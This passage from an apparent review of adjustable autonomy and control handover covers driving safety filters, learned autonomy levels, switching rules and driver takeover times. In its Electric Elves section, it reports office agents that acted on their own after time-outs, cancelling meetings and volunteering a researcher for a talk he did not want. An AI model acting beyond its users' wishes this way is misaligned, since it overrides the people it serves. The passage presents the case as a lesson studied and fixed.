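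Safety filters can annoy the people they protect. *Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025) compared two kinds in a racing simulator with 83 people, some of whom drove without a filter. One kind intervened only at the last moment and then took over completely. The other intervened earlier and made the smallest change that would keep the car safe. The earlier filter was active 30.3% of the time, compared with 19.7% for the last-moment filter, but its average change to the driver's input was about 40% smaller. Its drivers felt significantly more in control, and it was at least as good at preventing accidents. For choosing a level of automation, this suggests that how often the machine intervenes is a poor measure of how much control it takes away.

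Drivers clearly left the track less often with the gentle filter than with no filter, but the difference in collisions was not statistically significant. The filter also had no proof of safety. Calculating the safe states exactly would have taken too much computation, so the researchers spent more than three weeks training a neural network by trial and error to approximate them. They did not treat the other racing cars as opponents in the game, because an opponent can always cause a crash by swerving, and a filter that guarded against this would never let two cars race side by side.

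A filter thus removes the need to model the person at the controls, but not the people in other cars. It also works only if the machine can detect the danger and has an action that can avoid it. In the Philadelphia crash, the Mach-E's sensors detected the stopped car far too late for any filter to prevent the collision. Li and colleagues argue that overriding a driver is unsafe in general, because it is hard to model the surroundings fully. That seems too broad, since the automatic brake in the gap example prevents crashes that no alert can. But the difficulty of modeling the surroundings is a good reason to restrict overrides to dangers that the sensors can identify reliably.

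### Too many states, and some that nobody can see

The elimination method is fast relative to the size of the game, but the game grows quickly as cars are added. A model with 13 driver states, 100 possible gaps, 30 speeds for each of two cars and three controller modes has about 3.5 million states. Adding a third car, with its own 100 positions and 30 speeds, raises the number to about 10.5 billion. Feng and colleagues put the limit of the program they used at around 10 billion states for models like theirs. *Localized Attractor Computations for Infinite-State Games (Full Version)* (2024) points out that the elimination may never end if the number of states is infinite, as it can be when positions and speeds vary without limit.

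Filters have the same problem when they compute the largest possible safe region. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) describes methods that compute a smaller region, which is easier. This keeps the guarantee, but the filter may intervene in situations that were still safe. Designers of synthesised controllers can group similar states. Hajnorouzi and colleagues did this with their four headway levels, but they do not think that current synthesis programs could handle a translation of a full ACT-R model.

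The other difficulty is that a synthesised strategy may depend on the driver's mental state. The usual methods assume that the controller can observe the complete state of the game, but a car cannot observe whether its driver has just decided to brake. In the gap example, suppose that attentive drivers respond to an alert one step later and distracted drivers ignore it. If the automation could tell them apart, it could alert the attentive drivers at gap 2 and brake only for the distracted ones. Since it can't, it has to brake at gap 1 for everybody, including drivers who were about to respond.

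One solution is to keep track of every state the driver might be in, as Jeevanandam and Jain's estimator does for trust, and choose an action that is safe for all of them. But this makes the game larger again, because 13 driver states can form 8,191 different sets. The automation also needs to detect when the driver is not behaving like the model. Hajnorouzi and colleagues suggest that a controller should continually compare the driver's actions with the model's predictions. If a driver does something the model rules out, the proof no longer applies, and the controller should switch, if it can, to an action that doesn't depend on the driver's cooperation, such as braking.

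## Learning when to change the level from experience

A system that works with the same people every day can learn from their reactions when to act alone and when to ask. Researchers at the University of Southern California tried this in 2000 with Electric Elves, software agents that handled office chores for their research group. Each researcher had an agent called Friday, which tracked their location, rescheduled meetings if they were late, volunteered them as a speaker and ordered lunch. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes how the first version failed.

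That version learned from examples. For each decision, Friday recorded about a dozen facts about the situation and asked the user what to do and whether it could make such decisions alone in future. From the answers it built two decision trees (sets of branching questions), one to choose the action and the other to choose who should decide. If the choice fell to the user, Friday waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The developers therefore added a five-minute time-out, after which Friday acted on its own.

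Once the agents were running round the clock, they made some bad decisions. Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the division director and, after a time-out, volunteered Tambe for a presentation he did not want to give. In both cases it had generalised too far from its examples. Pynadath's agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because a time-out forced it to choose. Another agent delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

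The trees imitated users' past choices but did not account for how much harm a mistake would do. The time-out was also too rigid. Users took five minutes on average to answer at their desks and an hour on a handheld device. If a user who has not yet answered is equally likely to do so in any given minute, 63% of users at their desks answer within five minutes, but only 8% of those with a handheld do. The agent therefore nearly always decided for users who were out of the office, however important the meeting was.

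In the replacement, the developers set explicit penalties for keeping colleagues waiting, moving a meeting, interrupting the user and making a wrong decision. Delaying the same meeting a fourth time carried an infinite penalty. The agent planned sequences of steps. For example, it might ask the user, delay the meeting once to allow more time for an answer, and decide alone only if the user still hadn't replied. Users could add their own rules, and some prohibited moving meetings to lunchtime.

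The agents monitored nearly 700 meetings in seven months and did not repeat any of the four mistakes. Ten people used them daily. Such everyday use is rare in this research, but the users included the developers, and there was no controlled comparison. Tests of the planner showed that agents asked most often when moving a meeting was moderately disruptive. A wrong delay did little harm when moving the meeting caused little disruption, and the agent could confidently decide against moving it when the disruption would be severe. A simple rule such as "ask more as the stakes rise" would not have produced this pattern.

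### The level as part of the action

The replacement planner is a Markov decision process, a standard model for choosing a series of actions with uncertain results. To use it for function allocation, the designer makes the level part of the action. In state *s*, the system chooses an action *a* and a level *l* together, such as "cross the road" and "ask first". The lowest expected cost of finishing the task from *s* is

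*V*(*s*) = min over *a* and *l* of [*c*(*s*, *a*, *l*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *l*) × *V*(*s*′)],

where *c* is the immediate cost, including the person's effort, and *P* is the probability that the next state is *s*′. The sum covers every possible next state. If the state includes the current level, *c* can also include a charge for changing it.

Because *V* includes later costs, the system may request help before it reaches a place where waiting for an answer would be dangerous. A computer can solve the equation given *c* and *P*, but *P* depends on how a particular person will respond, which designers seldom know in advance.

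### Competence-aware systems

In *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020), the system learns the person's responses while it works. The main example has four levels, which differ from the SAE levels for cars. In the table, *T* is the probability that the machine's action leads to state *s*′, and τ is the probability that the person takes the system there. λ denotes the learned probabilities of the person's responses.

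| Level | What the person does | Probability that the next state is *s*′ |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Performs the action | τ |
| 1, verified | Approves or refuses in advance | λ(approve) × *T*, plus λ(refuse) if *s*′ is the current state |
| 2, supervised | Watches and can override | λ(no override) × *T* + λ(override) × τ |
| 3, unsupervised | Nothing | *T* |

Suppose a delivery robot gets through a certain door 90% of the time, and a person always does. The supervisor approves 70% of requests to open it, and overrides 20% of supervised attempts. The chance of getting through in one step is then 100% at level 0, 63% at level 1 (0.7 × 0.9), 92% at level 2 (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1) and 90% at level 3. The best level also depends on how much human effort each one takes, and level 0 takes the most.

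The designer sets limits, written κ(*s*, *a*), on which levels the system may use for each action in each state. These limits can reflect the law or the designer's caution. Basich and colleagues recommend tight limits where failure has serious consequences, such as near pedestrians, and looser ones where the consequences are minor. Limits that are too tight may keep the system from ever reaching the best level, but without any limits it learns slowly and may take dangerous actions while learning.

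The system has to try a level to learn about it, so it sometimes tries a neighbouring one, more often when it expects a low penalty for using that level. If the limits do not allow the new level, a person has to give permission first. Basich and colleagues call this gated exploration. A person must therefore approve every extension of the machine's authority, but not every later use of it.

They define the system's competence as the cheapest level for each action, given perfect knowledge of how the person responds. They prove that the system will eventually operate at its competence everywhere, whatever its first guesses about the person, if four conditions hold:

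- It keeps encountering every combination of state and action.
- Its estimates of the person's responses converge to the true probabilities.
- A chain of neighbouring levels leads from the starting level to the best one, and the person is willing to permit each of them.
- The person responds consistently, apart from small errors, and the probabilities of the responses do not change.

The proof sets no limit on how long this will take, and competence in this sense depends on the person as well as the machine. If the supervisor underrates a capable robot and keeps refusing permission, the robot's competence is low. The opposite error is more dangerous, because if the supervisor rarely overrides a poor robot, its competence is high and the system converges on a level that is too high.

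### Results with simulated supervisors

Basich and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot delivering packages across a campus. The robot had to cross roads and open doors. At first, it could only ask for approval at these obstacles or leave the action to a person. The table shows how its choices changed as it repeated the same delivery.

| Share of actions at each level | At the start | Delivery 25 | Delivery 100 | Delivery 150 |
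|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| 1, verified | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2, supervised | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3, unsupervised | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

The robot first asked a person, then worked under supervision, and finally acted alone most of the time, leaving one action in eight to a person. By delivery 150, after about 275 responses from the supervisor, it used the best level in almost all the states it could still reach. It used the best level in about 90% of all states, because it had stopped visiting many of them. When the start and destination changed with each delivery, it needed about 450 deliveries and 375 responses to approach 100% across all states.

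In the other test, an automated car had to pass an obstacle by driving into the oncoming lane. Before entering that lane, it had to get approval or hand the action to a person. Once in the lane, it could use supervised autonomy, because stopping to wait for approval was no longer safe. The car reached the best level in almost 90% of states with fewer than 60 responses, most of them in the first 20 attempts.

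These numbers are encouraging because the responses came from help that the system needed anyway, so nobody had to do extra work to train it. But the supervisors were simulated, and their answers met the assumptions of the proof. The model also leaves out the transfer of control, which matters greatly when a car is in the oncoming lane. In the car experiment, the final policy passed the obstacle entirely at level 3, where no supervisor is involved. If the system had reached that level by mistake, it would have received no overrides or other responses to learn from.

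A person may also base decisions on something that the machine's model omits. A robot might count the cars near a crossing, while its supervisor also considers visibility and the weather. The supervisor's sensible answers then look random to the robot. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that treats this apparent randomness as a sign that a feature is missing. If the system can't predict the supervisor's response in some state with enough confidence, it searches its unused sensor data for a feature that separates the approvals from the refusals. For example, a supervisor who approves half of all requests to open a door might be approving every request for a light door and refusing every request for a heavy one.

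In simulation, adding such features increased the robot's competence and lowered its costs. However, the method can find only features that the sensors record. It also assumes that the supervisor answers consistently. If a supervisor gives different answers in the afternoon because of tiredness, the system may attribute the difference to the doors.

### How many runs without an override are enough?

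An example with invented costs shows how a system of this kind might decide between asking and acting under supervision. Asking for approval costs 2 each time. A supervised action costs 0.5 for the person's attention, plus 10 if the person has to override. If the chance of an override is *p*, supervision is cheaper when

0.5 + 10 × *p* < 2,

which means that *p* must be below 15%.

If the system starts by treating every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely, its average estimate of *p* after some supervised runs is (overrides + 1) / (runs + 2).

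| Supervised runs | Overrides | Average estimate of *p* | Probability that *p* is below 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 15% |
| 5 | 0 | 14.3% | 62% |
| 18 | 0 | 5.0% | 95% |
| 12 | 1 | 14.3% | 60% |
| 29 | 1 | 6.5% | 95% |

After five clean runs, supervision looks better on average, but there is still a 38% chance that it is the worse choice. Being 95% sure that it is better takes 18 clean runs, or 29 runs if there has been one override. If the worst result of a mistake is a few extra overrides, switching to supervision after five runs is reasonable, since every further run adds information. If a late override could injure someone, the designer should wait for more evidence.

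The top row shows why exploration is necessary. Before any supervised run, the expected cost of an action is 5.5 under supervision, compared with 2 for asking. If the system always chose the option with the lower expected cost, it would always ask and never learn that the person rarely overrides it.

The same evidence provides very little support for leaving the system unsupervised. Starting from the same lack of information, the designer would need about 30,000 runs without a failure to be 95% sure that the system fails less than once in 10,000 runs. Eighteen runs are enough to justify moving from asking to supervision only because a person is still there to catch mistakes.

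### Learning who should drive

In *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020) consider traded control, in which either the person or the machine drives at each step. The total penalty for a trip includes a penalty for what happens on the road, a penalty for each step that depends on who is driving, and a penalty for each switch. A designer can make the system rely less on the person by raising the penalty for human control.

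Each step has two layers. In the first, the algorithm chooses a driver *d*, and the driver chooses action *a* in state *s* with probability *p*_d(*a* | *s*), which describes that driver's habits. In the second, the environment moves to the next state *s*′ with probability *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*). The algorithm estimates the two probabilities separately. The second does not depend on who is driving, so what the algorithm learns about the road from one driver also helps it with the next.

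Before each trip, the algorithm works out which descriptions of the drivers and the road are compatible with its data, then plans as if the most favourable one were true. This principle, called optimism in the face of uncertainty, makes the algorithm try options on which it has little data. If an option turns out badly, the data soon rule out the favourable description.

In each simulated trip, a car moved ten steps down a three-lane road. The penalty was 2 for driving over grass, 4 for hitting a stone and 10 for hitting another car. The machine had trained on roads without other cars. The simulated person misjudged the penalty for each lane at random, but coped better than the machine in heavy traffic. Over 20,000 trips, the algorithm learned to use the machine in light traffic and switch to the person in heavier traffic. With ten different simulated drivers, the algorithm shared the data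 about the road and did clearly better than a standard algorithm that could not.

Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues measure success by total regret, which is how much worse their method performs overall than a policy that knew the drivers and the road from the start. They prove that, with high probability, total regret grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of steps, so the average regret per step approaches zero.

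But low total regret does not rule out early accidents. Suppose that regret after *n* trips is 5 × √*n* and that each crash adds 10 to the regret. Total regret is then 50 after 100 trips and 500 after 10,000. Average regret per trip falls from 0.5 to 0.05, which suggests that the algorithm is learning well, but if crashes account for all the regret, there were 5 extra crashes in the first 100 trips and 45 more in the next 9,900. Optimism adds to this problem. The algorithm may give control to an untested machine in heavy traffic because it has no evidence that the machine will fail.

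The theoretical limit on regret is also very loose for an experiment of this size. Without its constants and logarithms, the largest term is

*L* × |*S*| × √(|*A*| × *T*),

where *L* is the length of a trip, |*S*| the number of states, |*A*| the number of actions and *T* the total number of steps. With 10 steps per trip, about 1,875 states, 3 actions and 200,000 steps, this comes to about 14.5 million. Hitting a car at every single step would have cost only 2 million. So unless the unstated constant is small, the proof guarantees nothing useful within 20,000 trips, although the simulated results were much better than that.

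### A switching rule for a person who may not step in

The human driver in that model always takes control when the algorithm assigns it. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) presents a model in which the person might not take control. The machine is in control, and the person can override it or the two can arrange a handover. An override succeeds with probability *p*, which represents the person's readiness to intervene.

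Let *D* be the future cost that the team would save if the person were in control instead of the machine. Let *h* be the cost to the person of switching and *a* the cost to the machine. In the simplest case there are three options:

- Leaving the machine in control saves nothing and costs nothing.
- Relying on an override saves *p* × *D* on average and costs *h*.
- Arranging a handover saves *D* for certain and costs *h* + *a*.

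An override is best if *D* lies between *h*/*p* and *a*/(1 − *p*). Such a range exists only if *p* is at least *h*/(*h* + *a*). In Banik and Hovakimyan's simulation, *h* was 0.3 and *a* was 0.2, so the threshold was 0.6. A person with a *p* of 0.7 should override when *D* is between about 0.43 and 0.67. If *D* is smaller, the machine should stay in control, and if it is larger, the person and the machine should arrange a handover. A *p* of 0.3 is below the threshold, so relying on an override is never best.

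The published rule seems to be wrong for people below the threshold. It calls for a handover whenever *D* is above *a*/(1 − *p*), which is 0.29 if *p* is 0.3. If *D* is 0.4, the team takes a loss of 0.5 to avoid a loss of 0.4. A designer can avoid this by comparing the losses from the three options directly.

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the rule on a simulated drone descending to a set altitude. The "human" was a second automatic controller that corrected errors faster but at a higher cost, with a value of *p* that changed during the descent. These are averages over 1,000 descents:

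| Strategy | Total cost | Switches | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rule | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |
| Always human | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Always machine | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Human takes over when the error is large | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |

The new rule incurred a 6% lower penalty than constant human control and an 11% lower penalty than constant machine control. (Banik and Hovakimyan's conclusion gives reductions of 35% and 47%, which these figures contradict.) Switching control when the error was large did worse than never switching. They attribute this to unnecessary changes, but this strategy changed control only half as often as the new rule. Timing is a likelier explanation, because in their model the penalty for switching grows with the drone's distance from its target.

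The new rule changes control nearly twice during the three-second descent. A real operator could not keep up with that, given the disturbance that Rowan found after a single change. The 6% advantage might disappear with a realistic value of *h*. The useful part of the model is that it makes the designer compare hoping that the person will step in with accepting the disruption of a handover that is sure to happen.

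### Learning when to stop

A system can also learn to recognise when it has left the situations it learned to handle, which Pritchett argued most autonomous systems cannot do. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies a system that imitates an expert and then has to work in a changed environment. One example is a self-driving car that learned on dry, sunny roads and then encounters a blizzard.

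The system has two kinds of recording. Those from the familiar environment show both the situations and the expert's actions. Those from the new environment show only the situations, like dashcam footage without the steering data. The method for an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation is as follows:

1. Keep every candidate policy that matches all the expert's recorded actions.
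2. Choose one of them to drive.
3. Use the footage from the new environment to choose a small group of the others as validators.
4. At each step, compare what the driving policy and the validators would do. Stop as soon as any validator disagrees.

On a dry road, the candidate policies mostly agree because the recordings of the expert have already ruled out those that drive differently there. On snow, some would brake early and others late, and the recordings don't show which the expert would do. Disagreement among the candidates is therefore a sign that the recordings don't cover the situation.

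The danger is that the true expert would have acted differently before any validator did. By symmetry, a small group of validators can be enough to limit this risk. If *K* validators and one rival policy are drawn at random from the same pool, the rival is no more likely than any of the others to be the first to disagree. The probability that it disagrees before any validator does is therefore at most 1/(*K* + 1), or 5% with 19 validators. Goel and colleagues use game theory to extend this from a random rival to every candidate, including the expert. The number of validators needed depends on the risk the designer will accept, not on the length of the trip.

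They prove that the resulting policy rarely stops in the familiar environment and that, in the new environment, it does almost as well as the expert until it stops. Both requirements are necessary, since a policy that always stopped would meet the second. The proof does not generally limit how often the policy stops in the new environment, so in a blizzard it might ask for help all the time.

Halving the permitted error requires about four times as many recordings. If the expert sometimes acts differently in the same situation, as people do, halving the error can require at least eight times as many recordings that include actions. The method also assumes that the expert is among the candidates, but Goel and colleagues show that the guarantee weakens gradually as the best candidate differs more from the expert.

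The version of the result in which the expert takes over when the policy stops is more relevant to cars. In this version, the cost of the whole trip is compared with the cost if the expert had driven throughout, so a policy gets no credit for stopping just before an unavoidable crash. But the time budget for the takeover is zero. The expert is assumed to take control in the same step in which the policy stops, to need no time to work out what is happening, and to drive as well as if they had been driving from the start.

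### When nobody overrides

All of these methods need people to respond in a stable way, but people adapt to the systems they use. Some users of Electric Elves started arriving a minute or two early for meetings, in case their agent decided they were late and delayed the meeting. In *Electric Elves*, Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) later drew lessons from the project about adjustable autonomy, privacy and social norms. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues assume that switching does not change how a person drives, but they accept that this is often untrue of real people.

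Basich and colleagues reply that a supervisor's responses will stabilize as long as the machine's abilities stay the same. They suggest a training period in which supervisors can learn what the machine can do. That is reasonable for a campus robot, but a software update can change a car's abilities overnight, and a single failure can change how much a driver trusts it.

Old data then become misleading. Suppose a system has had 200 supervised runs without an override, and after an update the person has to override it in 30% of runs. Using the formula from the earlier example, the estimated override rate would take about 200 more runs to rise above 15%. If the system counted only the last 20 runs, the estimate would take about 10 runs to do so. However, 20 runs can never show that overrides are very rare, so using only recent runs also limits how much autonomy the system can justify.

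A missing override is even harder to interpret, because the person may approve of the action or may not be watching. Suppose an attentive supervisor would override 20% of a robot's actions. The chance of 18 runs without an override would then be only 1.8%. If the supervisor notices only a quarter of the bad actions, the override rate falls to 5% and the chance rises to 40%, and if the supervisor is not watching at all, the chance is 100%.

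Supervised actions then look less costly than they are. With an override rate of 5%, a supervised action appears to cost 1.0, half as much as asking. But if another 15% of actions are bad and nobody stops them, and each costs 20, the true cost is 4.0, twice as much as asking. Fewer overrides can also lead to a higher level of automation, which leaves the person less to do and makes it harder to stay attentive, so overrides become even rarer.

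Banik and Hovakimyan's method for estimating *p* while the system runs has the reverse problem of treating approval as inattention. It lowers the estimate at every step without an override, even if there was nothing to correct. With one of their proposed update rules and a smoothing factor of 0.9 (an invented value), an estimate of 0.7 falls below the threshold of 0.6 after two such steps. The system would then treat an alert pilot who is satisfied with the machine as unreliable. Both methods make errors because they rely on the absence of overrides, which can mean either approval or inattention.

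A designer could count a quiet period as approval only with separate evidence that the person was watching. Cameras provide weak evidence of this, since the software in both Mach-E crashes classed the drivers as attentive. The designer could also keep asking for explicit approval now and then. In the example, replacing one supervised action in ten with a request raises the average cost only from 1.0 to 1.1, and the person has to answer. People can approve without thinking, so some requests should be for actions that an attentive person would refuse.

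The designer can also use the limits κ to exclude the most dangerous choices from learning. If controller synthesis shows that a car is safe only when it can brake by itself, the system should not learn to rely on alerts, however many trips pass without incident. The system can then learn which level to choose among those that remain safe even if the person does nothing, where a wrong estimate wastes time and annoys the person but does not cause a crash.

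## Carrying out the handover

A well-timed decision to hand over control is useless if the person cannot take it in time. Most measurements of how long this takes come from Level 3 driving, in which the driver may read or watch a video until the car asks for help. The handover then has six steps, some of which overlap:

1. The car detects that it is approaching a situation it cannot handle.
2. It warns the driver with a sound, a message or a vibration.
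3. The driver drops the other activity and looks at the road.
4. The driver works out what is happening.
5. The driver brakes or steers.
6. The driver brings the car back to steady driving.

If the car detects its limit late, no warning can make up for the lost time. *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2020) proposes a planner that simulates where the car's decisions will lead. If they lead to a situation the car cannot handle reliably, the car can warn the driver earlier or avoid the handover by choosing differently. The paper presents a design and a planned experiment, so it has no results on how much time the planner would gain.

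### First touch and stable control

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on these handovers and found that researchers stop timing the driver's response at different points. Some stop when the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. The review uses the first deliberate input, which researchers usually detect from a small turn of the wheel or from the brake pedal moving more than 10% of the way. Drivers get their hands and feet ready largely by reflex, and the time this takes hardly changes between situations, so a study that measures only the time to the first touch can miss the effect of a difficult situation.

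A meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which the review draws on, found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. The averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from real cars, the average was only 1.14 seconds, but people testing a manufacturer's car may be expecting to step in. The review also lists results from three experiments:

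| Situation | Average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Young drivers, light traffic, no other task | 2.6 s |
| Young drivers, heavy traffic, no other task | 3.5 s |
| Young drivers, heavy traffic, phone conversation | 3.7 s |
| Young drivers, light traffic, reading | 3.6 s |
| Older drivers, light traffic, reading | 4.3 s |
| Light traffic, phone conversation, visual warning only | 2.6 s |
| Light traffic, phone conversation, visual warning and vibration | 2.2 s |

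In the experiment behind the first three rows, heavy traffic added much more time than the phone did, and older drivers were about as fast as young ones. Older drivers were slower in the experiment with reading, so age may matter only in some situations.

None of these times includes the last step, stabilising the car. *DeepTake* (Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which drivers took 40 seconds to do this. A driver who brakes after two seconds may therefore drive worse than usual for much longer.

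How soon drivers take over and how well they then drive also seem to depend on different factors. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, analysed 466 simulated takeovers by 57 drivers. Drivers with better situation awareness responded sooner, especially in their reflexive actions. Takeover quality depended more on spare capacity, how far a driver's ability exceeds the demands of the task. A louder alarm might therefore make drivers take the wheel sooner without improving how they drive afterwards.

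### Why the slowest drivers matter most

Takeover times are typically skewed, with most drivers fairly quick and a few very slow. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, has this shape. Suppose that the median takeover time is 3 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithms (the log-spread) is 0.5. The share of drivers who miss a time budget of *B* seconds is

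1 − Φ(ln(*B*/3) / 0.5),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. For 7 seconds this gives about 4.5%, and for 10 seconds about 0.8%. In a million handovers, 45,000 drivers would miss the shorter budget and 8,000 the longer one.

The average in this example is 3.4 seconds, less than half of the shorter budget, so a designer who looked only at the average would see no problem. Keeping the median at 3 seconds and changing the log-spread shows how little the average reveals:

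| Log-spread | Average time | Miss 7 seconds | Miss 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.1 s | 0.2% | 0.003% |
| 0.5 | 3.4 s | 4.5% | 0.8% |
| 0.7 | 3.8 s | 11.3% | 4.3% |

From the first row to the last, the average rises by less than a quarter, while the share who take longer than 7 seconds rises almost fiftyfold. These values are assumptions. A log-spread of 0.5 corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.8 seconds, which is at the top of the range in the review's examples, but those examples came from volunteers who knew they were in an experiment.

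Even the 4.5% is too low if the time budget runs until the car would hit an obstacle, as it does in many experiments. If a driver needs 3 seconds to steer round the obstacle, a 7-second warning leaves only 4 seconds to take over, and 28% of the drivers in the example would take longer than that. A 10-second warning would leave 7 seconds, which would be too short for 4.5% of them.

Researchers have most often tested a time budget of 7 seconds for taking over, and Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers 10. In the eleven studies the review compares, the recommended budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues subtracted the takeover times from the recommended budgets and found that drivers had an average of 6.0 seconds left after taking over in 2.65 seconds. They call this remaining time the takeover buffer.

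The evidence for that 6-second buffer is weaker than it looks. In eight of the eleven studies, the researchers recommended the longest time budget they had tested or a longer one, so they could not have found the point where more time stops helping. In one of the few studies that tested much longer budgets, the researchers tried up to 60 seconds and considered 10 seconds acceptable.

More time can also have drawbacks. Drivers may mistake a very early warning for a false alarm, and they tend to take over later when they have more time. In one of the studies, the average takeover time rose from 2.1 seconds with a 3-second budget to 3.5 seconds with an 11-second one. Liang and colleagues therefore expect the quality of takeovers to rise and then slowly fall as the budget grows, though they present this curve as a hypothesis for others to test.

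### Predicting how a driver will respond

If the car could predict that a driver would be slow to take over, it could warn them earlier. DeepTake is a neural network that uses data from the 10 seconds before a warning to predict whether the driver will respond, how quickly, and how well. Its inputs include eye movements, heart rate, skin conductance, the driver's other activity, the state of the car and a questionnaire from before the drive.

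Pakdamanian and colleagues tested it on 17 people aged 18 to 30 in a simple simulator with a single monitor. Each person faced 45 situations while talking, reading, using a phone or doing arithmetic. Some situations included a false alarm, and others had a hazard but no alarm.

| Prediction | Categories | DeepTake | Best of six other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the driver responds | 2 | 96% | 92% |
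| Takeover time | 3 | 93% | 73% |
| Quality of the takeover | 3 | 83% | 82% |

DeepTake predicted takeover time with 93% accuracy, but only across three categories: under 2.6 seconds, 2.6 to 6.1 seconds, and longer. A correct prediction of "slow" therefore does not distinguish a driver who needs 7 seconds from one who needs 15. With five categories, accuracy fell to 77%, and the top category was still everything above 6.1 seconds. Timing stopped when the driver pressed two buttons on the wheel, which is closer to first touch than to stable control. DeepTake was barely better than the next method at predicting takeover quality, measured by how far the car moved sideways while avoiding an obstacle.

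Later research supports monitoring the driver for about ten seconds before the warning. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) got its best predictions from 9 to 14 seconds of physiological data, with a peak at 11. Skin conductance was the most informative signal, followed by heart rate. These signals can show whether a driver is tense or relaxed before the warning, but not what the driver will notice after it.

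Prediction is harder in the first three seconds after the handover, when the driver's state is changing quickly. In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier model that used a three-second window to separate good control from bad. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was only 64%. This isn't directly comparable with DeepTake's 83%, because the data and the measure were different, but it suggests that a model can predict well when a driver will act and still predict poorly what follows.

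### A time budget for each driver

The car can set a time budget by adding a buffer to the predicted takeover time. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) looked for the right buffer in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, using what appears to be the same experiment with 57 drivers. Each driver took over nine times in a simulator at 100 km/h, always 7 seconds before the car would reach a crash site in its lane. The researchers varied the traffic and the difficulty of a memory task the driver was doing when the alarm sounded.

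Every driver avoided a collision, but most would have liked more time. Heavier traffic led to harder braking, sharper steering and narrower margins, and drivers felt less safe. The memory task had a smaller effect. It also narrowed the margins and made drivers feel less safe, but it did not clearly change how hard they braked or steered.

Drivers who took over within 3 seconds wanted a median buffer of 6.35 seconds, and slower drivers wanted 5.30 seconds. The researchers had the car add the corresponding buffer to each predicted takeover time. On average, the resulting time budgets differed from what drivers had asked for by 13% less than a fixed 7-second budget did.

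The rule has an odd consequence at the boundary. A driver with a predicted time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, while a slightly slower one with a predicted time of 3.1 gets only 8.40. The straight line that Liang and colleagues fitted to the same preferences avoids this:

preferred budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14.

It gives 8.7 seconds for a takeover time of 3 seconds and 9.6 seconds for one of 4.

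The result is preliminary for larger reasons too. Nobody drove with an adaptive budget, and the comparison used preferences from the same experiment that produced the rule. Since most drivers wanted more than 7 seconds, a fixed budget of 9 seconds might also have beaten 7, and perhaps matched the adaptive rule. Designers need to know whether an adaptive budget beats the best fixed budget, just as they need to know whether a changing level of automation beats the best fixed level.

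The researchers also concluded that buffers of 5 to 6 seconds give the best results, but they did not vary the buffer themselves. It was the time left of the 7 seconds after the driver took over, so drivers with a 5-second buffer had taken over within 2 seconds. They may have done better because they were more alert or more skilled, and extra time might not help slower drivers as much. An earlier experiment that offered buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds found that drivers liked 4 seconds best.

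A personal time budget is most useful for the slowest drivers, who are also the hardest to study because any experiment includes few of them. Until a model can identify them reliably, it is safer to use predictions only to lengthen a budget that already suits most drivers. A wrong prediction then reduces efficiency somewhat but never gives a driver less time than the standard budget. The car must also detect problems far enough ahead to provide this time. At 100 km/h, a budget of 9.35 seconds requires detecting the problem 260 metres away.

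### Modelling the first seconds of driving

Sun and colleagues model the driver after the takeover, when the car may still be able to correct a mistake. Their starting point is bounded rationality, the idea that people try to act sensibly but have limited information, time and attention. They trained a simulated driver by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to reach its destination without crashing, and gave it three human limits:

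- It misjudges the distance to other cars, and its errors grow with distance up to a ceiling.
- It gives extra weight to anything that is rapidly getting closer, which can draw its attention away from other dangers.
- Its actions come late, by up to 2 seconds.

Four numbers set the strength of these limits, two of them for errors in distance. While a real person drives, the software keeps 20 guesses at the four numbers. It simulates the last half-second with each guess, gives more weight to those that reproduce what the person did, and uses the weighted guesses to predict the next 3 seconds. If it predicts a collision, the system gives a warning.

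To test this, 41 people aged 20 to 35 each made 32 takeovers in a simulator built around a real car's cockpit. The car was approaching roadworks on a motorway at 100 km/h, and the alarm came 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds ahead. The researchers then sampled 200 takeovers that had ended in a collision and checked how often each model had predicted it in time:

| Model | At least 0.5 s before | At least 1 s before | At least 2 s before |
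|---|---|---|---|
| Driver with human limits, updated while driving | 89.5% | 80.5% | 58.5% |
| Simulated driver without these limits | 41.5% | 12.0% | 0% |
| All cars keep their speed and direction | 22.0% | 19.5% | 15.0% |

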